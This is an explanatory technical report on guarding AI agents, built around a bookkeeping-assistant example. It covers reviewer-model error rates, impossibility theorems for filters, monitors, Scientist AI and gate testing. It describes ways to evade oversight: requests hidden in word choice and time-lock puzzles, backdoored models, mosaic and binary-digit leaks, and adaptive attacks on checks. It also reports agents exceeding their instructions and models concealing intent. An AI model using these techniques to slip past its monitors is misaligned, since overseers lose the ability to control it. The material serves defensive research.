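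### What a reviewing model gets to read

The main response to these problems is to have a second model review each tool call, in the context of the conversation, before the call runs. This review can catch calls that fixed rules miss. The stationery firm's planted invoice passed every rule at the policy gate, but the employee had only asked about the electricity bill. A reviewer given that question has a fair chance of flagging a 900-euro payment to a stationer as unrelated.

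Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented reviewer in wide use. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the user's project skip the review. Auto mode sends everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons step by step about the same material and decides whether to allow it.

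The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose because a persuasive excuse, such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier", can mislead the classifier. Anthropic also removes tool outputs because they can contain planted instructions. If a file tells the agent to send its passwords to some address for "validation", the classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can still refuse the tool call that would send the passwords to a stranger.

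Because the reviewer doesn't see the agent's prose or the tool results, it can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's number or made it up when the user never named a particular job. When Anthropic added both, the reviewer got worse at catching agents that exceed their instructions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

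OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the reviewer in its coding agent Codex, describes a different design, in which the reviewer sees the tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look things up itself. This gives it more facts to judge by but also exposes it to more planted text. It also reviews fewer actions, only those that need approval to go beyond what the sandbox or the tool's settings allow.

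### How often reviewers are wrong

The published error rates depend heavily on the test. A dash means that the test did not measure wrongly blocked actions.

| Reviewer and test | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | – |
| Claude Code, deliberately ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% | 31.9% |
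| Claude Code, dangerous commands in a study with paid testers | 11% | – |
| Claude Code, Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 7% | – |
| Codex, synthetic overeager actions and real approval requests | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Codex, synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | – |

The first row is the most realistic but also the least certain. Anthropic measured the 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but the 17% on only 52 actions in which an agent had really gone too far, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of these actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second stage therefore blocks fewer ordinary calls but misses more of the actions that go too far.

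In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, if an employee tells the bookkeeping assistant to "sort out the Harlow invoices", the reviewer could treat this as permission to pay a disputed bill. Anthropic has tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but has not found a version whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

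Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and ran them on simulated systems where the right job sat next to very similar ones that the agent had to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unauthorized, and auto mode let 115 of the unauthorized actions through (81%).

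Of those 115, 51 were file edits that the reviewer never received. When the agent couldn't find the command for deleting stored files or canceling a job, it sometimes opened the file that listed them and removed the entry, which had the same effect in this simulation. Many real systems don't keep their live records in the project folder, so that part of the result may not carry over. The 70.3% in the table is more worrying, since it counts only actions the reviewer examined. Ji and colleagues emphasize that they designed the test as a stress test and that it does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. With auto mode on, the share of tasks completed safely rose only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

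By August 2026, Anthropic had improved the reviewer and compared it with 1,053 paid testers. In each tester's session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused only about 5% of the time. Because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, a careful owner would surely do better. But the study is still a reasonably fair comparison with habitual clicking, since real users approve 97% of requests.

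Apollo Research, a safety organization, also attacked the reviewer, and the resulting changes cut the reviewer's miss rate from 12% to 7%. Most of the improvement came from giving it more facts, such as whether code was being sent to a public or private destination. This is consistent with withholding the agent's prose, because the reviewer needs context but should get it from a source the agent can't write to. At the bookkeeping company, ordinary code could attach the ledger entry and purchase order to each proposed payment.

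None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is Anthropic's most impressive result but its least useful for judging the reviewer, because the attempts covered only 72 scenarios and Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks without the reviewer. Testing on GPT-5.6 Sol shows more clearly what a reviewer adds. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's reviewer. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

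OpenAI's own figures come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The 0.7% for injections covers attempts to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate rose to 9.8% when the team added destructive deletions and tampering, though the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and they warn that it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look routine or do its damage inside the sandbox.

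### Which failures a reviewer can repair

A reviewer helps most when the wording of an action is ordinary but its target is wrong, provided the reviewer has the facts about the target. It can compare a payment with the request and the ledger, which a text filter cannot do. A fixed rule is still better where it can settle the matter, as with an invoice the company has already paid, because the reviewer misses 17% of the time.

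It can also catch some forbidden combinations, since it receives the earlier tool calls in the same session. It would miss the combination of the two employees' totals unless somebody gave it both chats. Preventing combinations across sessions requires limits on the tool itself, such as fixed categories for totals or a daily cap on payments to each supplier.

When other programs read the chatbot's output, how well review works depends on where it happens. Anthropic reviews a task when one agent delegates it to another, because the second agent would treat the task as a request from its user. It also reviews the second agent's actions before the results come back, but at that point it only adds a warning. A reviewer is unlikely to know how every spreadsheet program will interpret every cell, so spreadsheet exports should still store cells as plain text.

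A reviewer that checks tool calls won't catch an image in a chat answer, because displaying an answer is not a tool call. The chat window itself has to block the image from loading.

Even a reviewer with good judgment has to finish before the executor sends the money, because the company can't recover a payment that the reviewer wrongly approves. If the assistant attempted ten unauthorized payments of 900 euros in a day and the reviewer missed 17% of them, the company would lose about 1,500 euros on average. On a bad day the reviewer might miss all ten, but the bank's daily limit of 5,000 euros would stop the sixth payment.

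## What has been proved about the limits of filters and of action checks

Better training can lower the error rates of filters and reviewing models, but not always to zero. Since 2023, computer scientists have proved that some filters must make mistakes however well they are built, and that some checks on actions can avoid mistakes entirely. These theorems concern idealized models and filters, so they apply to real systems only where their assumptions hold.

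### A puzzle that takes a fixed time to solve

A filter is normally much smaller and faster than the model it protects. If the filter were equally powerful, a company could replace the untrusted model with the filter's model, and would also have to ask who checks the filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this difference in speed.

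The method uses a time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 to keep a message unreadable until a later time. The person who makes the puzzle can create it quickly, but anyone else has to compute for a set period to open it. Adding more computers doesn't shorten this period, because each step needs the result of the one before.

The puzzle gives the solver a starting number r, a number of steps t, and a number n that is the product of two secret primes, p and q. The solver squares r, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, squares that, and so on, t times in all:

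s = r^(2^t) mod n

The puzzle's maker knows p and q, and can use them to shrink the exponent first:

e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1), and then s = r^e mod n

For example, let p = 7 and q = 11, so that n = 77, and let r = 2 and t = 10. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. The saving is small here, but with a billion steps and a 2,048-bit n, the maker needs a few thousand multiplications while the solver needs a billion. The answer s then serves as the key to an encrypted message.

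Nobody has proved that solvers lack a shortcut, though nobody has found one in decades of use. A large quantum computer could quickly find p and q and open the puzzle. Newer puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with those.

### Hiding a request in ordinary words

A prompt full of random digits would look suspicious, so the attacker hides the puzzle in the choice of words. Language models pick each word partly at random. Suppose a program that writes innocent prompts has produced "Please write a poem about the", and is equally likely to choose "sea", "rain", "winter" or "harvest" next. Normally two random bits decide the choice. The attacker uses two bits of the puzzle instead, so that 00 gives "sea" and 10 gives "winter". The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits, so the finished prompt looks like any other prompt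 from the same program. Anyone who has that program can recover the bits from the words.

Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a source of harmful prompts and a language model that answers them, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The model in the proof extracts the bits from every prompt, does the squarings and checks whether the result decrypts to a harmful request. If it does, the model answers that request, and otherwise it writes the poem. The filter doesn't have time to do the squarings, so it can detect only a request for a poem.

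The formal version of the theorem covers only filters whose running time stays below a certain power of t, not every filter that uses less computation than the model. If that power were one half and the model did a trillion squarings, the theorem would cover filters limited to about a million steps, but not a filter that ran for a tenth as long as the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the result when it reports that any safety system with fewer computational resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities.

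Two related theorems apply even when the filter is more powerful than the model. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model has a public key that the attacker can use, no filter can detect the harmful prompts in any realistic amount of time. A company that downloads a model from a source it doesn't trust cannot count on a prompt filter to make it safe, because the model may have such a backdoor.

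A filter could also rewrite suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them. Ball and colleagues connect this idea to watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify a text as a particular model's output. If a watermark survives a certain kind of edit, an attacker can write harmful prompts that survive a filter limited to edits of that kind.

### Harm that no filter can compute

An output filter has more information than a prompt filter because it can read both the prompt and the answer. But Ball and colleagues prove that for some definitions of harm, no efficient output filter works, even if it has more computing power than the model.

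In this proof, the model hides the puzzle in its answer. Solving the puzzle takes more steps than any filter could finish, but the model can create it quickly because it chooses the primes.

The proof defines harm with a "harmfulness oracle", a function that assigns a level of harm to every answer and that neither the model nor the filter can consult. Ball and colleagues choose an oracle that counts an answer as harmful when the puzzle hidden in it has a harmful solution, even if nobody can open the puzzle. They compare the oracle to nature, which determines how harmful an answer turns out to be. Their more realistic example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. Similarly, the bookkeeping assistant might propose a payment schedule that looks sound in March but leaves the company unable to pay wages in November.

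The theorem proves that such definitions of harm exist, but not that they cover the harms people usually worry about. For example, a filter can recognize Anna's salary if the assistant prints it in plain figures. A version with a shorter puzzle is easier to imagine in practice. The filter might have half a second to check an answer, while an accomplice outside the company has a week to solve the puzzle.

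From these results, Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They compare the arrangement they reject to a brain in a vat, with a filter on each side and a robot waiting for its commands. In their view, no external filter can make such a brain safe without access to the model's weights and architecture.

That conclusion is too broad for a system whose only dangerous outputs are tool calls. A request hidden in a poem might get the bookkeeping assistant to propose a payment to a thief, but the policy gate compares the payment with the supplier file, so it doesn't need to find the hidden request.

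### Which rules a filter can enforce exactly

Ball and colleagues limit the filter's computing time. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) remove that limit in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* and ask whether a perfect filter exists, meaning one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

The proof assumes that the model can produce any finite text, given the right prompt and the right random choices. Under that assumption, a perfect filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can correctly determine, for any text, whether the policy forbids it.

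An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the filter, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose someone has a perfect filter and wants to know whether a text is forbidden. They can try prompts and random choices one after another until the model produces that text, which must happen eventually because the model can produce any text. They then give the filter the prompt and the text, and the filter's output is the answer. This search and the filter together form an algorithm that decides the policy, so an undecidable policy cannot have a perfect filter.

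For an undecidable policy, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it perfect, and no perfect filter exists for such a policy. A filter that blocks everything forbidden therefore also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

Many natural policies are undecidable. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant may write small programs, and the company forbids any program that would pay an account outside the supplier file. Someone could write a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and pays a thief if it finds one. To determine from the text whether this program breaks the rule, the filter would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

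The general argument replaces that search with an arbitrary program and adds an instruction to pay the thief when the program finishes. Assuming the original program makes no such payments itself, the combined program is harmful exactly when the original finishes. A filter that judged all such combinations correctly could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

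### Why a monitor can succeed where a filter fails

A monitor checks each action just before it happens and can stop the program, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. It lets the Goldbach program search for any length of time, and stops it if it tries to pay an account outside the supplier file.

Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce any rule that names a set of harmful actions, meaning that it stops every harmful action and never interferes with a program that doesn't attempt one. The proof is short because the monitor only has to compare the next action with the list. The guarantee holds only if the monitor receives every action and can stop each one in time. These conditions are close to those that Anderson's panel set for a reference monitor in 1972.

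A monitor can also enforce rules about sequences of actions if an algorithm can decide which sequences are forbidden. The bank's daily limit is such a rule, because the monitor can add up the payments to find which one would exceed it.

The advantage disappears when the harm lies in the content that an action delivers. If the rule is "never send an email that contains a false statement", the monitor can stop the email, but it first has to determine whether the text contains a false statement, which is the same problem a filter has to solve. The table compares the two approaches for a model that can produce any text.

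| What the rule forbids | Exact filter on the text? | Exact monitor on the actions? |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase from a fixed list | Yes | Yes |
| A false statement about whole numbers | No | No, because the statement itself breaks the rule |
| A payment by a program to an account outside the supplier file | No | Yes, by stopping the payment |
| A message that leads a perfectly obedient reader to cause harm | No | Only if the monitor can stop the reader's actions |

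The obedient reader in the last row is an idealized one who carries out any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues stress that the result is not a theorem about persuading people.

The comparison gives builders a reason to put the strictest check at the point of action. A few lines of code at the only route to the bank can enforce the rule "Do not pay an account outside the supplier file", because it restricts an action. No filter can be expected to perfectly enforce "Do not write anything that could lead to a fraudulent payment", since that depends on what the text means and what effects it has. An organization that needs a guarantee should therefore look for a version of its rule that names actions. If there isn't one, as with a chatbot that gives medical advice, Amer and colleagues recommend writing the rule as a tolerated error rate for a stated kind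 of use and attacker.

### Harmful wholes from permitted parts

Both kinds of check have trouble when the forbidden thing never appears in one piece, as with the two spending totals that together revealed Harlow Paper's prices. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls one way of exploiting this a mosaic prompt. Its example is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Each function of the program can be harmless on its own, so a user who knows how the functions fit together can request each one in a separate chat and assemble them afterward.

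The assistant could leak a salary even if it could only reply "Good morning" or "Good afternoon". An employee could ask it to write Anna's monthly salary as a binary number and reply "Good morning" if the first digit is 0 and "Good afternoon" if it is 1. Thirteen such chats, one for each digit, would reveal any salary up to 8,191 euros, and every answer would pass an output filter.

These attacks have practical limits. The questions about binary digits are unusual, so a filter on prompts could flag them. The user also has to know how the parts fit together, and in some cases a user with that knowledge already has most of the harmful content.

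Glukhov and colleagues also prove that a filter receiving only the answer cannot block forbidden content in every possible code without blocking every answer. If the user and the model have agreed on a code in the prompt, a list of four suppliers' names might stand for the digits of a salary. Any text could be a coded version of any other text of limited length.

Amer and colleagues point out that a perfect filter always exists when outputs have a maximum length. This is compatible with the result of Glukhov and colleagues because the two groups define forbidden text differently. Amer and colleagues start from a fixed set of forbidden texts, while for Glukhov and colleagues the same text can be harmless to one reader and forbidden to another who knows the code. The strict form of the result about codes need not apply to an exchange classifier, which also reads the prompt and may find the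 agreement there, but such a classifier is still vulnerable to mosaic prompts.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and control what each user and each source of data can reach. The bookkeeping company already did this for salaries when it removed payroll from the ledger search. If the assistant cannot look up Anna's salary, it cannot reveal the salary's binary digits.

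### How much the theorems matter in practice

One objection to Ball and colleagues' proofs is that nobody would build the models they describe. An ordinary chatbot doesn't search every prompt for a hidden puzzle and spend a fixed time solving it. The researchers accept that the model may be "contrived", but answer that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on programs running on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in which a thief took more than 60 million dollars by exploiting a flaw that had seemed a theoretical edge case. The example is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that ordinary models will have this weakness.

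A simpler attack provides better evidence. According to Quanta Magazine, another team that included Jaiden Fairoze of Berkeley hid forbidden requests in an easy puzzle that the models could solve but their filters could not. The attack exploited the gap in ability that the theorem describes, and it worked against Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, which companies had built for ordinary customers. Fairoze said the team "didn't really use any actual cryptography". Developers can train a filter to recognize a known puzzle, and a filter that also checks the model's answer has another opportunity to block the attack.

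The theorems also set no minimum for a filter's average error. Nearly all everyday traffic comes from a finite, though enormous, set of texts. A filter could in principle store the correct verdict for each of these texts and block everything else. It would let nothing forbidden through and would almost never block a permitted answer in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues show that such a filter exists for any policy and any error tolerance above zero, although no general method can produce it for an undecidable policy.

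A maximum length makes a perfect filter possible for the same reason, but the list of verdicts would be too long to write out. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens.

A low average error is also less reassuring when someone is trying to cause errors. Suppose that a fraction α of all uses are attacks, that a fraction σ of those attacks succeed, and that each success costs at least λ. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the average loss per use:

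average loss ≥ α × σ × λ

If one use in 1,000 is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs at least 900 euros, the average loss is at least 0.09 euros per use, or 90,000 euros over a million uses. This minimum doesn't depend on the filter's accuracy on ordinary traffic.

NIST draws practical advice from a related proof that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, published in May 2026. Vassilev adapts Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical proof to argue that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, unless it refuses all prompts and makes the product useless. The proof does not show how to find the prompts that work. Vassilev recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have.

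The theorems do not cover filters that read the model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probe does. The model in the first proof has to decrypt the harmful request before answering it, so a probe might detect the request at that point even though the filter on the prompt could not. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their results, but doubt that anyone could guarantee the reliability of such methods. A model built to deceive might also disguise its activations. Probes may work well in practice, but nobody has proved that they are reliable.

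Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, define a secure system the way cryptographers do, through a game in which an attacker with stated abilities tries to make the system violate a condition. They split the condition into one part for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and prove that separate modules can handle the parts and together meet the whole condition. This does not contradict Ball and colleagues, who call a similar separation impossible, because Villa and colleagues take the condition as given. They accept that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system. The modular approach is therefore most promising for rules that someone can write down precisely, such as those on payments.

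A monitor may perfectly enforce the wrong rule. The rule about the supplier file allows a payment to a thief who has got onto the file, and it would block an urgent payment to a plumber who isn't on it, even if the office is flooding. Amer and colleagues are especially concerned about harm from blocking too much. A security tool might withhold an unfamiliar technique that somebody needs to recognize a weakness, and users can't easily object to the loss of information they never received. The researchers want organizations to count such losses as safety problems and to give named people the time, information and authority to change the rules.

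### Scientist AI as a guardrail

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, worry that very capable AI agents will deceive their overseers to protect their own goals. As a better judge, they propose a "Scientist AI" that has knowledge but no goals and outputs only a probability.

It has two parts. A world model generates causal explanations for what people have observed, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how likely an answer to a question is. The system treats the sentences in its training data as evidence about what people have written, without assuming they are true. An invoice that includes "this account has been verified" would count as evidence that somebody, possibly a thief, wrote those words.

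As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would estimate the harm that another system's proposed action could cause. Safety rules are ambiguous, so it would estimate the risk of violating a rule under every plausible reading and block the action if any one of those risks exceeded a threshold. Suppose the rule is "do not harm the company", the threshold is 1%, and the assistant proposes to delay a payment to Harlow Paper. The guardrail might put the risk at 0.2% if "harm" means losing money and at 4% if it means losing the supplier. It would block the delay because the second figure exceeds the threshold. This makes a badly worded rule less likely to let harm through, but it also leads to more refusals.

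Bengio and colleagues do not promise complete safety. They compare their aim to the standard in aviation, where regulators accept a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion flight hours, and admit that nobody can yet measure the risks of AI so precisely. In the short term, they plan to build the guardrail by fine-tuning an existing model, which gives weaker assurances than training a Scientist AI from scratch.

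LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, has since developed the argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) and a shorter summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The proposed training method never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, so the predictor has no incentive to manipulate anyone. To cause serious harm, it would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and training penalizes the inaccuracy this would require. LawZero argues that, under the paper's stated assumptions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Separate code that people can audit would carry out any actions.

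Ball and colleagues object that a Scientist AI weaker than the agent it guards would face the same hidden prompts as any other filter. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guardrail has to match the agent's intelligence. Ball and colleagues ask why, in that case, anyone would use the untrusted agent at all.

A predictor estimates risks, so the company still needs a system to read invoices and propose payments. Using two equally capable systems roughly doubles the computing required, which may be worthwhile if one of them has no goals of its own. The theorem about speed doesn't apply to a guardrail as powerful as the agent, but the theorems about secret keys still do. The guardrail can avoid their limits by judging the agent's proposed actions, since a hidden prompt does no damage to the bank account until it leads to a payment.

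The theorem about outputs is harder to answer, because honesty does not help a judge that lacks the computing power to detect the harm. If one in a million of an agent's plans conceals a harm that no efficient test can detect, the best honest estimate of the risk is one in a million for every plan. A guardrail with a threshold above that lets all the harmful plans through, and one with a lower threshold blocks every plan.

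Ball and colleagues suggest that in some situations an action can be judged only by carrying it out, so a judge needs the ability to act. But a guardrail that must allow the harm to recognize it gives no protection. Where a small trial is possible, ordinary code can run it and report the result to the predictor. Before sending a new supplier 1,840 euros, the bookkeeping company could send one euro and ask whether it arrived, and the predictor would not need access to the bank.

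The assumptions behind LawZero's predictor still need testing, so it is premature for LawZero to call it the "ideal solution" for monitoring advanced AI. LawZero says its safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. If the predictor works as intended, it would be less likely than today's reviewing models to help an agent conceal something. The bookkeeping company could then use it in place of the second model that reviews payments, but would still need the gate's fixed rules and the bank's daily limit to guard against the predictor's honest mistakes.

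## Testing the separation and the filter

The gate and the filter need different tests. The company's rules give a definite right answer for most payments, so a tester can send the gate forbidden payments and count how many get through. The filter checks huge numbers of mostly harmless messages, so its error rates mean little unless the tester also knows how rare harmful messages are.

### Sending attacks straight to the gate

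The obvious way to test the bookkeeping assistant is to plant an instruction in an invoice and see whether a payment goes out, but if none does, the tester can't tell whether the gate stopped it or the model ignored the instruction. If the model ignored it, the gate wasn't tested, and next year's model may follow the instruction.

Fokou ran into this problem while testing Parallax in early 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful request, whether or not Parallax was switched on. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, readily proposed deleting files. Fokou therefore replaced the model with a program that sends harmful tool calls straight to the boundary, as if an attacker had taken over the model completely. Fokou calls this assume-compromise evaluation. For the bookkeeping assistant, a short script could send the gate a payment to an unknown supplier, then one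 for an invoice the company has already paid.

Parallax has four principles. Cognitive-executive separation means the model runs in a process with no access to files or tools, and can only propose actions. Under "adversarial validation with graduated determinism", an independent validator checks each proposal. It starts with fixed rules and moves on, if necessary, to pattern matching and a small trained classifier, then a separate language model, and finally a person. Information flow control attaches sensitivity labels to data. Reversible execution saves a copy of whatever a destructive action would change, so that somebody can restore it. Parallax also tests its sandbox at every start. The model's process attempts actions such as writing a file and opening a forbidden connection, and the system does not run if any attempt succeeds.

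The test had 280 attacks in nine categories, including disguised commands and attacks on the validator itself.

| Setting | Attacks blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No validator | 0 of 280 | Not tested |
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Strictest | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

At the strictest setting, the trained classifier checks every kind of action that reaches it, and it caused 14 of the 18 false refusals. It was trained to detect planted instructions in text, not to evaluate actions. The default setting skips the classifier for seven kinds of action, such as sending email, and leaves those to the language model. The language model caused the other four false refusals, although it checks those commands the same way at both settings. Fokou attributes these four to variation between runs, so the zero in the default row may be partly luck.

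Fokou wrote both the system and the tests. Early runs showed that no rule protected certain files containing passwords and keys. Fokou added rules for these and 17 patterns for attacks on the command line, then reported the improved results. That is a sensible way to improve a gate, but it means the 98.9% was measured on attacks Fokou had already studied. Fokou also acknowledges that Parallax doesn't inspect a script before running it, so a compromised model could write a malicious script to a file and then run it with an innocent-looking command.

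Fokou tested harmless actions one at a time, so the results also give little information about useful work. Suppose a gate wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions and a task takes ten. If the errors are independent, 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of tasks finish without a false refusal. At the strictest setting's false refusal rate of 36%, about 1% would. A test of 50 harmless actions can miss a 5% rate, since a gate with that rate would still allow all 50 about 8% of the time.

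### Attackers who try again

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) report both completed tasks and successful attacks. They simulated an agent with 13 tasks and 12 tools, and a separate program judged each attack by what the tools actually did. One simulated attacker got a single attempt, while another got up to 25 and remembered which versions of the attack the checks had blocked. In a third test, the model obeyed every planted instruction.

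| Check | Attacks that succeed in one attempt | Within 25 attempts | With a compromised model | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Marked untrusted text and an AI detector | 7% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Simple checks on arguments | 15% | 85% | 92% | 96% |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 15% | 31% | 62% | 98% |
| Permissions tied to the task | 4% | 8% | 23% | 98% |

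The simple and hardened checks performed differently only when the attacker could vary the arguments, for example by adding a second recipient to an email or using a web address that resembles an approved one. A tester who tried each attack once would have concluded that the checks were equally good.

The 23% in the last row corresponds to three of the 13 tasks. The remaining attacks used permitted actions with false or misleading content, such as a false report, and none was among the most damaging kinds.

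The detector's figure of 100% within 25 attempts is less reliable, because the simulation assumes that such defenses weaken with every attempt. When Aljumaily and colleagues ran two small real models against a fixed set of attacks, marking and a detector cut the rate at which the models obeyed the attacks to 12% for one and 0% for the other. They did not test real models against an attacker who adapts, but they cite a study by Nasr and others that did. That study tested 12 recent defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

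### Safe parts, unsafe whole

A system can leak data even when each of its parts works as intended. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. The test included a planted instruction to send a secret there too.

When a sandbox blocked the network, no attack did any harm, but the agent couldn't upload anything, so it completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another. The researchers then added a program outside the sandbox to send requests that a guard had approved. This let the agent upload files again, but it also allowed the leak, because the guard checked where each request was going and not what it contained. A further check blocked any request containing a complete line from the secret file, but two attacks got past it by sending the secret value without the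 rest of its line.

Singh and Srinivasa found these leaks by checking what the receiving server got. A log of blocked actions would not have shown them, because nothing had blocked the requests. The study is small and uses a single model, but this method suits any system. The bookkeeping company should judge its tests by the statement of a test bank account rather than the gate's log.

### Breaking the gate on purpose

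A gate can pass every test because the tests are too easy. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, moved the gate from the earlier study to Linux, where it gave the right verdict in all 61 cases on both runs. Jing then put 50 deliberate defects into the gate, one at a time, and reran an expanded set of tests, which detected 46 of them. One of the four undetected defects left "su", a command for switching to another user's account, off the gate's list of privileged tools.

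Software engineers call this mutation testing, and the bookkeeping company can do it by hand. If the developer deletes the rule against paying an invoice twice and every test still passes, the tests don't cover that rule.

The test results also depend on the state of the test machine. When Jing deleted one decoy file from it, the tests caught 47 of the 50 defects instead of 46.

Hand-written tests tend to miss inputs that nobody thought of. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes tests of Shaw's own system, which can check an agent's actions at four points using the same policy. The hand-written tests found no disagreement between the four checks, but a further 1,360 program-generated cases found one. The check for coding agents never consulted the policy if an argument contained a whole number of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more. When set to fail closed, the system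 refused the call but recorded no decision. At the default setting, it did not stop the call, so a compromised model could have avoided the check by including such a number in an argument.

Shaw also deliberately made the checks lose part of a request. In 97 of 217 such cases, the verdict stayed the same, and only a comparison with the recorded request revealed the fault.

Some gates are designed to fail open. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, the gate lets a call through when a check crashes, because the designers wanted to avoid false refusals. That may be tolerable in a simulated airline office, but a company that buys a gate for its payments should make a check crash during a test, so that it learns whether the gate fails open before an attacker finds out.

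### Proving a verdict instead of sampling attacks

An agent that withstands every attack on a list may still be vulnerable to others, however long the list is. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead defines what it means for an agent to be secure and proves whether particular designs meet the definition. Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, verified the results.

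The definition compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan and have the same gate, but the reference agent's model never obeys planted instructions. An agent leaks if the attacker can send the same messages in two runs that differ only in the user's secrets, and see different results. In outline, the agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂:

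agent leaks the difference between s₁ and s₂ ⇒ reference agent can leak it too

Suppose the bookkeeping assistant is meant to tell any supplier, on request, whether the company has paid their invoice. A planted instruction that extracts the same fact is harmless under this definition, because an ordinary question would have revealed it. If a planted instruction extracts the bank balance, the agent is insecure, because the reference agent would never reveal the balance.

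Dongol's main theorem is that a planted instruction can't add a leak if a gate withdraws every tool the instruction could call at the moment the agent first reads untrusted content, and never restores those tools. This holds for any plan, provided that each instruction triggers a single call and the model's choice of when to obey doesn't depend on the secrets or on the gate's answers. If the gate withdraws the tools even one step later, the instruction can leak data the agent already holds.

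Dongol judged 25 small example designs. Ten are secure against the attacks considered, nine leak, and whether the other six are secure depends on what the attacker can see or on some other assumption. For example, a design that approves a tool for a single use leaks, because a planted instruction can use the approval before the intended message is sent. A design that approves one exact message is secure against an attacker who sees only the contents and order of messages, but an attacker who can also time them may learn something. For a design that leaks, the proof gives a concrete test: two secrets, one message from the attacker, and the visible difference between the runs.

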